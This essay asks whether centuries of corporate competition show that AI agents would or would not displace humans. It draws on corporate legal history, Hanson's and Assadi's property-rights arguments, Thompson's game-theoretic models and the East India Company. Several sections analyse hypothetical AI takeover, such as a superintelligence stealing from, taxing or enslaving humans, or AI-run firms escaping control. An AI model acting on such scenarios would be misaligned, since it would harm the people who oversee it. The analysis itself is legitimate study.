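# Do competing corporations show that AI agents would, or would not, displace humans?

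## Corporations as artificial persons, and what a precedent would have to show

A corporation is an organisation, created by state law, that the law treats as a person in its own right. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and it continues to exist after its founders, owners and managers die or leave. Nearly all large businesses in market economies are corporations, so much of the world's productive wealth legally belongs to non-humans.

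An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by acting in the world, for example by buying, selling or writing code. If large numbers of such agents came to compete in the economy, they might push people out of it, or at least leave them unable to influence it. Corporations look like a precedent. They are powerful and non-human, they have competed for a long time, and people still work, buy, own, vote and make the law. Writers disagree about whether that history is a reason to expect the same with AI agents, and much of the disagreement is about what corporations are and why people have kept these roles.

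### The legal form

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, whether a human or an organisation. The term doesn't imply that an organisation has anything like a mind. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) treats legal personality as a convenient label for a bundle of rules. Some of these rules separate the firm's assets from those of its owners. Others determine who may sign contracts for the firm and how an outsider can sue it without tracking down every shareholder.

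A corporation is a separate legal person mainly because of the rules about its assets. Suppose a woman owns a tenth of a shipping company and goes bankrupt. Her creditors can take her shares, but they cannot seize a tenth of a ship or force the company to sell one. Armour and colleagues call this entity shielding, and they argue that private contracts could not reproduce it, because the owners would need a matching promise from each of their personal creditors. A corporation therefore depends on the state from the day it is formed.

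Limited liability provides the reverse protection, shielding shareholders' personal assets from the company's creditors. If the shipping company fails, its creditors can take the ships but not the woman's house. She can lose only what she put in, so she can spread her savings over many companies without monitoring any of them.

A corporation's perpetual existence follows from its other features. Because shares can be transferred and no shareholder can withdraw her portion of the assets, the company continues while everyone connected with it changes. The idea is older than the modern business company. In *A new understanding of the history of limited liability*, the legal historian Harris (2020) quotes William Blackstone's 1765 digest of English law, which lists "perpetual succession" first among the powers of every corporation.

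Shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires managers to run the company and checks their larger decisions. Votes and profits normally go in proportion to the capital each shareholder supplied. Delegating control in this way partly separates the people whose money is at stake from the people who spend it, which creates a principal-agent problem. This is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your interests instead of their own. According to Armour and colleagues, most of corporate law is a response to problems of this kind.

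Shareholders own shares in a company, not its assets. Pagano (2026), in *The corporation from the Middle Ages to intellectual monopoly capitalism*, describes the corporation as both a person and a thing, since it owns property and is itself bought and sold. Both aspects matter when comparing corporations with AI agents, because a corporation can act against the wishes of almost any individual human, but a human with enough money can buy it.

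### Four centuries, unevenly filled

The business corporation is usually dated to 1600, when the English East India Company received its charter. Its Dutch counterpart followed in 1602. These companies combined the corporate form already used by medieval towns and guilds with money from shareholders. They also held monopolies, so they faced little competition in much of their business. For the next two centuries, a business could become a corporation only through a charter from the Crown or a special act of the legislature, and few did. Harris puts the number of British joint-stock companies, meaning firms with common capital divided into shares, at 24 in 1740 and 61 in 1811.

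During the nineteenth century, American states opened incorporation to almost anyone. Previously, a state had to pass a law for each new company, a system that Hilt (2017), in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*, describes as slow, sometimes ruinously expensive and a serious source of corruption. In 1811 New York let manufacturers incorporate by filing a certificate, but only if they made textiles, glass, metal or paints. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* (2026), these were mainly goods that Americans had imported from England before trade disputes interfered. The law also capped each company's capital at $100,000 and its life at twenty years. Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois passed similar acts and then repealed them. Connecticut's act of 1837 was the first that neither listed the permitted industries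 nor set an expiry date. By 1860, Hilt finds, the vast majority of states and organised territories had a general incorporation law.

Britain introduced incorporation by simple registration in 1844, passed its Limited Liability Act in 1855, and in 1862 adopted a Companies Act that became the model across its empire. In 1889 New Jersey allowed corporations to own other corporations, and Pagano recounts that this attracted Rockefeller's Standard Oil. Chains of ownership could now run through several companies before reaching a beneficial owner, the human who finally receives the gains from an asset.

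According to the OECD's *Global public markets and corporate ownership*, about 44,000 companies were listed worldwide at the end of 2024. They were worth USD 125 trillion, with half of that value in the United States. Mondo Visione, a financial-markets news service, published a figure of USD 151.94 trillion for the end of 2025.

Limited liability came later than most accounts suggest. Pagano, like many others, credits the chartered trading companies with it, but Harris argues, with better evidence, that they had nothing of the kind in the modern sense. Blackstone's list of corporate powers omits it, and so does the list of privileges that the Bubble Act of 1720 barred unchartered companies from claiming. It was absent because early companies borrowed little and creditors had no procedure for closing an insolvent one. The York Buildings Corporation, for example, showed the first signs of insolvency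 around 1720 but survived until Parliament dissolved it in 1829. Even New York's 1811 act, as the courts read it, left shareholders liable for a second sum equal to their stock, and California held shareholders liable for a proportionate share of company debts until 1931. Harris concludes that full limited liability became universal only in the twentieth century, which leaves legal personality as the trait that corporations have had all along.

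This history provides less than four centuries of evidence, because large numbers of ordinary corporations have competed across most trades only since roughly 1850. Legislators at first withheld the traits that make a corporation look most like a free-standing agent, such as an unlimited lifespan or the power to own other corporations, and later granted them on documented dates.

### What it would mean to push people aside

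Displacement here means a loss of human influence over the economy and society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this disempowerment and distinguishes a milder and a more severe form.

Displacement is relative if people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. For example, a retired couple with a good pension might live as comfortably as ever in a town where data centres have become the main landowner and taxpayer, but the council no longer plans the town around people like them. Displacement is absolute if people can no longer secure basic needs. The couple would reach that point if the data centres bid up the price of land and electricity until the pension no longer covered rent and heating. Kulveit and colleagues expect that relative displacement could arrive during rapid growth, and that the prosperity might hide it.

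The claim that corporations never sidelined humans can mean that they caused no absolute displacement or that they caused no relative displacement. Corporations have plainly not caused absolute displacement across society as a whole, since incomes rose in the countries that industrialised as corporations expanded. Relative displacement is much harder to rule out, because it comes in degrees and comfortable people have little reason to notice it.

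Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions serving them: explicit control and implicit alignment. Explicit control is deliberate steering through votes, laws, strikes and boycotts, as when shoppers avoid a supermarket until it drops a supplier. Implicit alignment is the tendency of an institution to serve people because it cannot function without them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all help to produce it, mostly for their own reasons, and none of them has to care about the person who drinks it. She gets the coffee because she has money, which she has mainly because she can do work that somebody will pay for.

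The two overlap more than their definitions suggest. A strike is explicit control, but it works only to the extent that the employer needs the strikers. If the employer stops needing them, the legal right to strike can remain unchanged but become useless.

### The argument from precedent

In its simplest form the reassuring argument has four steps:

1. Corporations are non-human agents with goals of their own.
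2. They have competed with one another for centuries.
3. That competition did not sideline humans.
4. Therefore competition among AI agents would not sideline humans either.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay by Katja Grace, makes a related but more careful argument. Grace took a standard argument that advanced AI would probably ruin the human future and replaced the AI systems with corporations. Most of the steps still held. Since hardly anyone regards corporations as an existential threat, she concluded that the original argument proves too much. This is a weaker claim than step 4, because it shows only that the case for alarm lacks a premise, which someone may yet supply. Grace mentions some possibilities, including that corporations consist of humans, who can to some extent restrain them.

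Step 1 is fairly well supported. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that corporations meet a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent, since they take in information about their surroundings and act on them in pursuit of goals. His most vivid example is Apple, which fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers reasoned that this could not have happened if Jobs and the company had been the same agent. But it was other people at Apple who removed him. The example therefore shows that a large corporation is distinct from any one of its humans, but not that it could want something and get it with no humans inside at all, as AI agents might be able to do.

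Step 2 depends on which organisations are sampled. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. If the worry is about the most powerful AI systems, the fair comparison is with the most powerful human organisations, and the record of governments may be less reassuring than that of corporations.

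People who accept the analogy tend to disagree at step 3. Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, has observed that they draw three opposed conclusions, mostly along political lines. Some say that corporations are a menace, as misaligned AI would be, and should be controlled far more tightly or abolished. Others say that corporations have made people enormously richer with fairly minor side effects, so if misaligned superintelligence looks like this, there is little to fear. Still others think that societies have learned to keep corporations in check well enough to benefit from them, and that the same methods might work on AI.

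People use the same analogy to support all three positions. Those in the first camp reject step 3, while those in the second accept the whole argument. Those in the third accept that humans kept their place but credit this to particular arrangements. If they are right, step 4 holds only if somebody builds similar arrangements for AI. Deciding which camp is right requires an account of what actually protected people, which the likeness between corporations and AI agents doesn't provide.

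A past outcome therefore supports a forecast only if what caused it will still be present. Consider a family whose house beside a river has stayed dry for forty years because of a dam upstream. If the dam is about to be removed, the forty dry years don't show whether the house will flood next year. To predict that, the family would have to look at the river itself.

The candidates for the dam are dependences, meaning things that a corporation needs and only humans have supplied, or similar needs on the part of the state above it. There are four:

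- Labour: corporations have had to hire people to make things and to take decisions.
- Customers and owners: their revenue has come from human buyers, and their capital and profits have belonged in the end to human owners.
- Law: legislatures write the rules under which corporations exist, and courts can punish or dissolve them.
- States: the governments behind that law have themselves needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight.

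People may keep their place even if one of these causes fails, because the others could still hold. But the causes may also fail together. Someone who loses her wages also loses most of her influence as a customer, and a government that no longer depends on taxes from wages has less reason to respond to her. A company run by software, however, might not need human labour but still be subject to the courts.

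The historical record offers little evidence for distinguishing these possibilities. Kulveit and colleagues note that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to see because nobody has ever seen its absence, and the argument from precedent has the same problem. Practically every corporation since 1600 has employed people and sold to people, under a government that needed people. When all the possible causes are present in every case, adding more cases won't show which of them produced the outcome. The most useful evidence comes from companies and states that needed people somewhat less than usual.

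## The view that corporate competition is a reassuring precedent

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2009 that people can live alongside powerful AI much as they already live alongside powerful organisations. In *AI Risk, Again*, a March 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he called large organisations "super-intelligences" in effect, compared with any individual human, and added that "we mostly keep our orgs under control". Matthias Benkard, a blogger who rejects the argument, reports that Hanson also emphasises that firms improve themselves. If so, self-improving agents more capable than any person already exist and haven't destroyed the world.

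Hanson accepts that control of organisations is imperfect. The people who run them use their position to take more than they need to be paid, at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Economists call the excess a rent. A jet that a company buys for its chief executive's holidays is an example. Hanson treats the size of these rents as a rough measure of how badly control fails, and he thinks competition keeps them tolerable, presumably because a firm whose managers take too much loses business to one whose managers take less. He expects AI-run ventures to be harder for humans to control, because their human owners would be slower, less competent and culturally more distant from the AIs running them. But he argues that even if rents rose by a factor of two or four, humans would still have a rich and growing future. He doesn't say where these factors come from, and his conclusion might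 not hold if rents rose by a factor of fifty.

The argument also relies on legal liability. Hanson wrote in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, that "the most likely AI scenario looks like lawful capitalism". In that scenario, many organisations supply many AIs, and those whose products misbehave lose customers and pay damages. AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* gives the example of a household robot that stabs its owner instead of putting the knife in the dishwasher. The family sues, other people buy a different brand, and manufacturers learn from the failure. Hanson would extend liability law, and perhaps require companies to carry insurance, where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the company that caused it.

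All this assumes that each venture stays small relative to the rest of the world. Hanson compares the worst failures to military coups and to managers who steal from shareholders, which hurt those involved but usually do little harm to anyone else. He expects ventures to stay small because innovation mostly comes in many little steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), his evidence included the speed of the best locomotives over time and the distribution of citations among academic papers, neither of which is dominated by a few giant leaps. He therefore gives little weight to the scenario, long associated with his former co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one AI system suddenly outgrows the rest of the world. In the same interview he put human-level AI at least a century away, a forecast that now looks much less plausible. However, AI could arrive sooner and still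 be spread among many competitors.

AISafety.info adds the condition that AI systems remain subject to the law. If an AI product dismantled the courts, people could no longer switch to a rival. No small venture could do this alone, but many acting together might.

### Do cleverer agents cheat more?

Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019) responds to a version of the worry that the principal-agent problem gets worse as the agent gets smarter. He writes that economists have studied agency problems at length and have not found that smarter agents are more troublesome, all else equal. They typically model the agent as perfectly rational, and so as smart as an agent can be, and the losses they predict are still modest. He gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the estate, and argues that it is far from obvious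 that the child does worse by hiring abler ones.

The argument depends heavily on "all else equal." Hanson lists conditions that do make agency harder, including hidden actions, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. An AI agent that works alongside thousands of copies of itself, faster than anyone can read its records, could be worse on at least two of these without being any smarter. The twelve-year-old also has adults outside the estate who can take the stewards to court if they rob her.

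### Kuipers as an ally

Kuipers, who classed corporations as intelligent artificial agents, also considered the risk of robots taking over the world "very small". He pointed out that humans already share a society with artificial agents whose interests are tied to human interests.

Kuipers supports this view less than he seems to. His paper contains little argument for the low estimate beyond the implausibility of robots bent on extermination, and he didn't think coexistence with corporations was going especially well. He described large companies that negotiate with sovereign states as peers and spend heavily to influence voters. He worried that humans faced subjugation, though no more danger of extinction than chickens or dairy cows. He thought people could avoid this if corporations took on responsibilities beyond making money. He also imagined a company "with no humans at all, workers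 or even shareholders", and considered it a plausible goal for firms that see human work purely as a means. His paper is good evidence that people can live with artificial agents for a long time, but the conditions may be poor.

### Law before shared values

Hanson's best-known statement on the subject is *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias. He had asked his students what kind of robots they would like, and most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Experts at a workshop were happy to have impressive robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were focusing on the wrong things.

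If you had to leave your country and choose another, he wrote, you would want a place where your skills were in demand, goods were cheap, and nobody was likely to rob or kill you. You wouldn't look for a nation of short, sickly people or study how its citizens answer surveys about their values. If you were retiring, you would care less about demand for your skills but still want to be safe from theft.

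He applied the two choices to two periods. While robots are roughly as capable as people, humans are like working migrants and should want able, law-abiding partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans are like retirees with no skills to offer, and they need the robots to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans, and the world is rich enough, a human "retirement income" would buy "a comfortable if not central place".

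*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a sympathetic reply to Hanson's post, argues that law also has a practical advantage, using companies as an example. If customers pay a company to make cheap red paint, it may pollute water they also care about. Outsiders can't tell whether the company values clean water, but they can find out whether it broke a rule against dumping. People therefore judge friends by their values but control organisations with rules, and by the same reasoning rules should suit anything smarter than an organisation. The reply limits this argument to a world where AI improves gradually and human society as a whole remains stronger than any one AI for a long time.

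Hanson concedes a lot with "comfortable if not central". He predicts relative displacement but denies that it must become absolute. He made the same point in 2023, writing that AIs might gradually come to hold more of the world's wealth until humans were no longer at the centre of running civilisation, even if they lived well. This alarms him less than it does most people. He told AI Impacts that every generation has had to hand the world to successors whose values it couldn't control.

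### A model that removes the protections one at a time

Hanson argues mostly by analogy. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, develops a related idea in a series of small game-theoretic models in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He imagines a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans, that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own, so it can either buy the zinc or steal it.

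At first, humans can still punish a superintelligence that steals, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The superintelligence does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it buys, and worst if it steals and is punished. So it buys whenever the threat of punishment is believable, and the threat is believable only if humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. Companies today are mostly in this position. A company that would save money by dumping waste in a river won't do so if it expects a large enough fine. The threat protects owners whether or not they produce anything, so a pensioner with a warehouse full of zinc is as safe as a miner, provided that the state is stronger than the thief.

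Thompson then makes the superintelligence too strong to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals next door. Humans can now respond to theft by moving some of their zinc production into a rival's territory. The local superintelligence never buys, because it can always do better by taking. But it can skim, which means taking little enough each year that people stay. Let S be what it gets in the year it steals everything, T what it gets each year from skimming, and s the smaller amount it gets each year after a theft has driven people away. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. It skims if

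δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted loss from driving people away, and the right side is the extra gain from stealing today. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the superintelligence skims as long as δ is at least 0.5, so moderate patience is enough. Humans also need a rival to move to that would take less from them than the local superintelligence would if it stole, perhaps because the rival has little use for zinc, and the rivals must not collude.

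Thompson next considers a case with no rivals, where humans cannot leave. The same inequality applies, with T now standing for a tax. Theft still reduces future takings, but now because people who lose everything stop making much zinc. The economist Mancur Olson used this logic to explain why a settled dictator may treat his subjects better than a roving bandit would. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since a digital mind has no natural lifespan, and so to rule as a "rational autocrat". He acknowledges that the same logic covers slavery. Humans could therefore avoid catastrophe in this model and still suffer greatly, because a patient slave-owner would feed, treat and educate them only to the extent that doing so raised their output.

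In a final version, the superintelligence gets only one chance to take anything. Humans protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the superintelligence wants more zinc, it must pay in advance. It does so if it is patient enough, and otherwise ignores the humans.

Outside the first version, then, humans are safe only because they produce something that the superintelligence wants and can't get as easily without them. Thompson assumes this by setting T larger than s, so that a living, working population yields more than a plundered one. If the superintelligence could instead seize the mines and run them with its own machines for a yearly gain of 7, against 6 from taxing humans, then s would exceed T, and no value of δ below 1 would satisfy the inequality. Patience would then give the superintelligence more reason to take the mines, because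 it would value every later year of running them itself.

Thompson defends his assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a task to someone worse at it if your time is better spent elsewhere. A superintelligence might be better at making zinc but prefer to spend its thinking on interstellar engineering. Comparative advantage gives it a reason to use humans who are already there, but doesn't show that their output would be worth the land, energy and food they use. Hanson himself gave an example that weakens the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2010): when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer do enough useful work to justify their upkeep.

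Thompson argues that a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans would have little reason to steal from them. If its activities harmed people as a side effect, they could bribe it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to offer. But a bribe has to be something the recipient wants, and by assumption humans have very little that this superintelligence wants.

### Why nobody robs the retired

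Hanson's retiree is safe despite producing nothing, so that safety needs a different explanation. In the Quillette essay, Hanson asked why working adults don't kill retired people and take their savings. Most people would say it's because we care about one another. Hanson replied that economists give more credit to legal punishment, social disapproval, and the fear that a first successful grab would make it easier for others to do the same to the grabbers.

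Real retirees have other protections that he leaves out. They vote, often in large numbers, and the judges and police who protect their savings are human, have elderly parents and expect to grow old. None of these protections would carry over to a society whose courts and police were AI systems.

Hanson has a partial answer, because his retiree has moved abroad. A British pensioner with a flat in Spain can't vote for the Spanish parliament, but her flat is still about as safe as her neighbours' flats. She doesn't need a vote because Spaniards want the same property law for themselves, and a separate law for her would be troublesome. Hanson's condition about using the same law is meant to protect humans in the same way. Whether it would depends on whether AI systems would need secure property badly enough to keep a law that also protects people who are of no use to them.

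Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, has made the fullest case that AI systems would respect human property. In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last edited in January 2026, he asks why the other forty-nine American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would win a war. He thinks fellow feeling is part of the reason, but the main reason is that every other owner would fear being next, and people who fear losing what they have stop working and investing. He concludes that owners of every kind, including AI systems, would want to leave human property alone, even if humans lived entirely off rents and dividends.

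Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalised industry and requisitioned grain. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A civil war was going on at the same time, so the policy was not the only cause. The Bolsheviks also needed the work of the peasants whose grain they took, whereas Assadi's claim is about robbing people whose work nobody needs.

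Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that AI systems could agree to cut out owners who contribute nothing while honoring their commitments to everyone who contributes something. Assadi replied that AI progress would make today's useful systems obsolete too, so a weaker AI with savings would see that a rule against useless owners would one day apply to itself. He mentioned retirement as a parallel but didn't want to rely on it much, since humans have special norms about old people.

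The reply works if AI systems expect to become useless while still owning things. It is weaker if their makers can keep upgrading them, as Filan suggested, though Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. The reply also assumes that owners would be robbed because they are useless. If they were robbed because they are human, an AI that was becoming useless would have less to fear.

Assadi doubts that the line would fall there, since most possible divisions of the world never lead to war, but his own examples include some that did. In the 1830s the United States drove the Cherokees and other tribes off land that treaties had promised them. He argues that this harmed the United States, because other tribes had less reason to trust American offers and the wars with them grew worse. But property rights among the settlers survived. The nineteenth-century colonisation of Tasmania is an even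 stronger counterexample, and he concedes that total expropriation there may have been rational for the colonisers. He concludes that the danger is greatest when a separate and far stronger society of AI systems meets humans suddenly, and least when many different AI systems grow up inside mixed organisations. He puts the chance of an explosive, software-driven takeoff at 5 to 10 percent. Hanson similarly advised in 2010 that humans and robots should live intermingled and under the same institutions.

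For the gradual case he draws a comparison with corporations. Amazon is far better at organising people and capital than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and the man's property is safe from it. That is true, but police and courts stronger than Amazon would stop it if it tried to take the ice-cream cart. This is Thompson's first version again. Corporations have respected the property of weaker people under states that could punish them, so we can't tell from their record how much of that restraint came from a shared interest in secure property.

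An agent also has to own something to have an interest in secure property. Corporations do, but AI systems at present don't, which is one reason Assadi wants to let them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) would also give AIs the contract and property rights that corporations already have. Even if AI systems respected property, they could tax idle humans heavily without alarming one another, since owners everywhere live with taxes. They could also outbid humans. Hanson's example is a house with a sea view, which is no great loss, but humans could also be outbid for farmland or electricity.

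Even perfectly secure property rights protect only people who own property. Hanson divides the future world into three groups: the AIs, those who own AIs or the things AIs need (such as hardware, energy and land), and everyone else. He says almost everybody alive today belongs to the last group. If AI suddenly took over most work, they would lose their wages and most of their wealth, and without enough charity "most humans might starve". He suggests that people, or benefactors acting for them, buy insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if robots take most jobs. They would have to buy it while they still had wages to pay the premiums.

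## The view that corporations have already escaped human control

Several writers reject the reassuring view's assumption that people control existing organisations. Like Hanson, they regard corporations as powerful artificial agents, but they think people have already lost control of them and should expect to do no better with AI.

### Machines made of people

Runciman (2023), a political theorist at Cambridge, makes the most careful version of the case in *The Handover*. He argues that for hundreds of years people have been building artificial versions of themselves with superhuman powers, in the form of states such as the United Kingdom and corporations such as BP. People built them to live safer and richer lives, and it worked. Economies that had barely grown for millennia began to grow rapidly, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this the First Singularity, borrowing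 the futurists' word for the moment when machines transform human life.

The success also made people dependent on these institutions. If a city's food, water and wages come through companies and government departments, its residents can't simply switch those institutions off when they do harm. Runciman holds the same institutions responsible for world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage, and he thinks nobody can be sure they remain under control.

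Runciman defines an artificial agent by its ability to act, which doesn't require thought. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating without knowing anything. This is his reply to the objection that a corporation is just people, so calling it a machine is a figure of speech. He is wary of saying that a group has a mind of its own, because people have often used that idea to tell dissenters to be quiet, but he doubts that anyone can explain what modern states and corporations do by adding up their members' intentions.

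His main evidence is that people can copy modern states and companies. Ancient Rome and the Catholic Church were enormously powerful and lasted longer than any modern state, but he doesn't count them as robots, because earlier societies found it very hard to transplant their institutions. A modern state or company follows a blueprint that works in very different places. He points out that Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous but have little else in common. General incorporation laws fit this description well, since every company formed under one has the same basic parts, whoever its directors are.

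Like Apple's firing of Steve Jobs, this shows that a corporation can replace any particular person, but not that it can do without people. Runciman largely accepts this. He writes that states and corporations have so far "not been able to escape entirely from their human origins and make-up", but that thinking machines may change that. He imagines states, corporations and AI systems cooperating and leaving humans out, since all three are inhuman and may have more in common with one another than with us.

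Similarity is a poor reason to expect cooperation, because states are very similar and have fought one another throughout their history. A better reason to worry is the concession that corporations have stayed partly human because they have human staff. If that is right, software that replaces the staff could remove the human part without any alliance between machines.

Runciman doesn't want to abolish states and corporations. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of Runciman's book, Blake Smith reads him as arguing that they will be the best means of restraining AI if people first repair their politics. That advice makes sense only if people still have some control over states and corporations.

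### Executives on the same side as the machine

In a 2017 essay published by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Jeremy Lent argues much more bluntly that people who fear runaway AI have overlooked a runaway force that already exists, which he calls "the Corporation". He says it pursues returns for investors, has no interest in human welfare, can't go to prison and need never die.

Much of Lent's history is wrong. He claims that the founders of the first corporations designed them to limit investors' liability, which Harris's work contradicts. He gives the wrong first name for Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, and his editors had to remove a fake quotation from Abraham Lincoln. He also writes that sixty-nine of the world's hundred largest economies are corporations. The figure seems to come from the campaign group Global Justice Now, which compared companies' sales with governments'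 revenues. A supermarket's sales include everything it pays to farmers and wholesalers, so sales are a poor way to compare its power with a country's.

But Lent is right that a multinational can build its factory wherever unions are weak or environmental laws are lax, so governments compete to attract it by offering what it wants. A government might therefore keep all its legal powers over corporations but lose investment by using them. Lent's remedy, however, is for governments to grant charters only to companies that adopt social and environmental goals alongside profit. If governments can still do that, people haven't lost control of corporations, though they may be failing to use it.

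O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, adds an explanation of why human managers don't provide much protection. Tim O'Reilly, who runs a technology publishing company, accepts that corporations have humans in the loop who often try to restrain them. But companies pay their executives and directors partly in stock options, so the people who are supposed to restrain the pursuit of profit get rich when it succeeds. In his words, they have "the same reward function as the machine they are asked to govern". Similarly, a factory safety inspector who earned a bonus for every hour the production line kept running would have little reason to stop it.

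O'Reilly's example is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to weaken their planned warnings. Purdue did great harm, but it is a poor example of his mechanism. It had no publicly traded shares and belonged to the Sackler family, several of whom sat on its board. Its owners firmly controlled the company, even though the public did not.

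### Whose control?

Purdue shows why "out of control" is too vague to test. It can mean at least three things.

- A corporation escapes the public when voters, courts and governments can't stop it from doing things that harm them.
- It escapes its shareholders when managers can run it for their own benefit, or simply as they please.
- It escapes every human when nobody, inside or outside, could change its course, even if they all agreed that they wanted to.

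Only the third would make corporations a precedent for AI agents that nobody controls, because the first two move power from some humans to others. Fixing one of those two can also make the other worse. Boards introduced stock options largely to stop managers from neglecting shareholders, but if O'Reilly is right, the options made it harder to get managers to consider anyone else.

Some people who believe in the third kind of escape mean something weaker. Suppose ten fishing companies are emptying a sea, and all ten chief executives would like to stop. Each could change her own company's course, but if she does so alone, she will lose her investors and her board will replace her with someone who keeps fishing. This is a serious problem, and competition among AI agents could produce it too. But a government can solve it by limiting all ten companies' catch, so whether humans have lost control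 depends on whether the public has lost control of the government.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the most extreme case on record. For its first century and a half, it mainly bought spices and cloth in Asia and sold them in Europe. It operated from fortified settlements on the Indian coast and kept some soldiers to guard them. In the 1740s, when Britain and France were at war, it began recruiting many more soldiers, mostly Indians under British officers, to fight the rival French company.

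In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it and defeated him at Plassey the following year. Clive had about 3,000 men against an army many times larger, but one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed in advance to hold back his troops. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler, and he rewarded it with large payments and Clive personally with £234,000. After another victory, at Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, where at least 20 million people lived. The historian William Dalrymple notes in *The Anarchy* (2019) that the Company still ran all this from a London head office with thirty-five permanent employees.

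Before the grant of 1765, the Company shipped silver to India to pay for cloth. Afterwards, it could buy Bengali cloth with Bengali taxes. It still needed people in Bengal to farm, weave and serve as soldiers, but it didn't need them as customers, shareholders or voters. It therefore comes close to a kind of case that most histories of corporations lack, in which a company had power over people who had very little power over it.

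The rains failed in 1769, and by the following summer people across Bengal were starving. The East India Company cancelled very little of the land tax and increased it for the next year. Some of its employees and their agents bought up rice and sold it at famine prices. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. He also reported that the Company had still collected more in 1771 than before the famine, because its collectors had "violently kept up" the revenue. Estimates of the deaths range from a little over one million to ten million. A government that depended on the survivors' goodwill would have had more reason to stop collecting, although the Company did not cause the drought and earlier rulers had also taxed hungry peasants.

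Parliament intervened mainly because of the Company's finances. The Company had promised high dividends based on Bengal's taxes, but its wars cost more than it expected and its employees took much of the wealth for themselves. When a credit crisis hit London in 1772, the Company couldn't pay its debts and asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and attached conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 placed a governor-general and a council of four over the Company's Indian territories, set up a supreme court in Calcutta, banned officials from accepting presents and made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India.

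The new council spent years quarrelling with Hastings, the first governor-general, and Parliament tried again in 1784. The India Act created a Board of Control, consisting of ministers and other privy counsellors, which could direct the Company's civil, military and revenue policy. Shareholders could no longer overturn decisions the Board had approved. The Company kept its trade and the right to appoint most of its own officials.

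The 1784 act also declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the wish and honour of the nation, but the conquests continued. Dalrymple puts the Company's army at nearly 200,000 men in 1803, twice the size of Britain's own. Letters took about six months in each direction, so London usually learned of a war well after it had started. But Richard Wellesley, the governor-general responsible for many of these wars, was a politician the government had chosen, and the Company's directors complained bitterly about the cost. By then the Company was serving the state's purposes at least as much as it was evading control.

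Parliament ended most of the Company's Indian trade monopoly in 1813 and all of its trading in 1833, after which the Company only governed. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers mutinied, and much of northern India joined the rebellion. After British forces suppressed it, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown. The directors unsuccessfully objected in a petition that their employee John Stuart Mill drafted. The Company remained a legal entity until 1874, and Indian taxpayers continued to fund its shareholders' dividends.

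The people of Bengal never had any control over the Company. The small part of the British public that could vote had some through Parliament, which could have revoked the Company's powers at any time. But Parliament took ninety-three years from the tax grant to revoke them completely, and many of its members owned Company shares. Shareholders also had trouble controlling employees on the other side of the world, though some didn't much mind. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people bought the stock for a say in "the appointment of the plunderers of India", since a shareholder with votes could get a nephew a job there.

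Some humans always had control over the Company. Clive, Hastings and Wellesley made the decisions, and tens of thousands of soldiers had to carry them out. The Company lost its territory after many of those soldiers refused to obey. An AI-run company with an automated army wouldn't face that risk, so Parliament's eventual victory over the Company is less reassuring than it might seem.

### Breaking up Standard Oil

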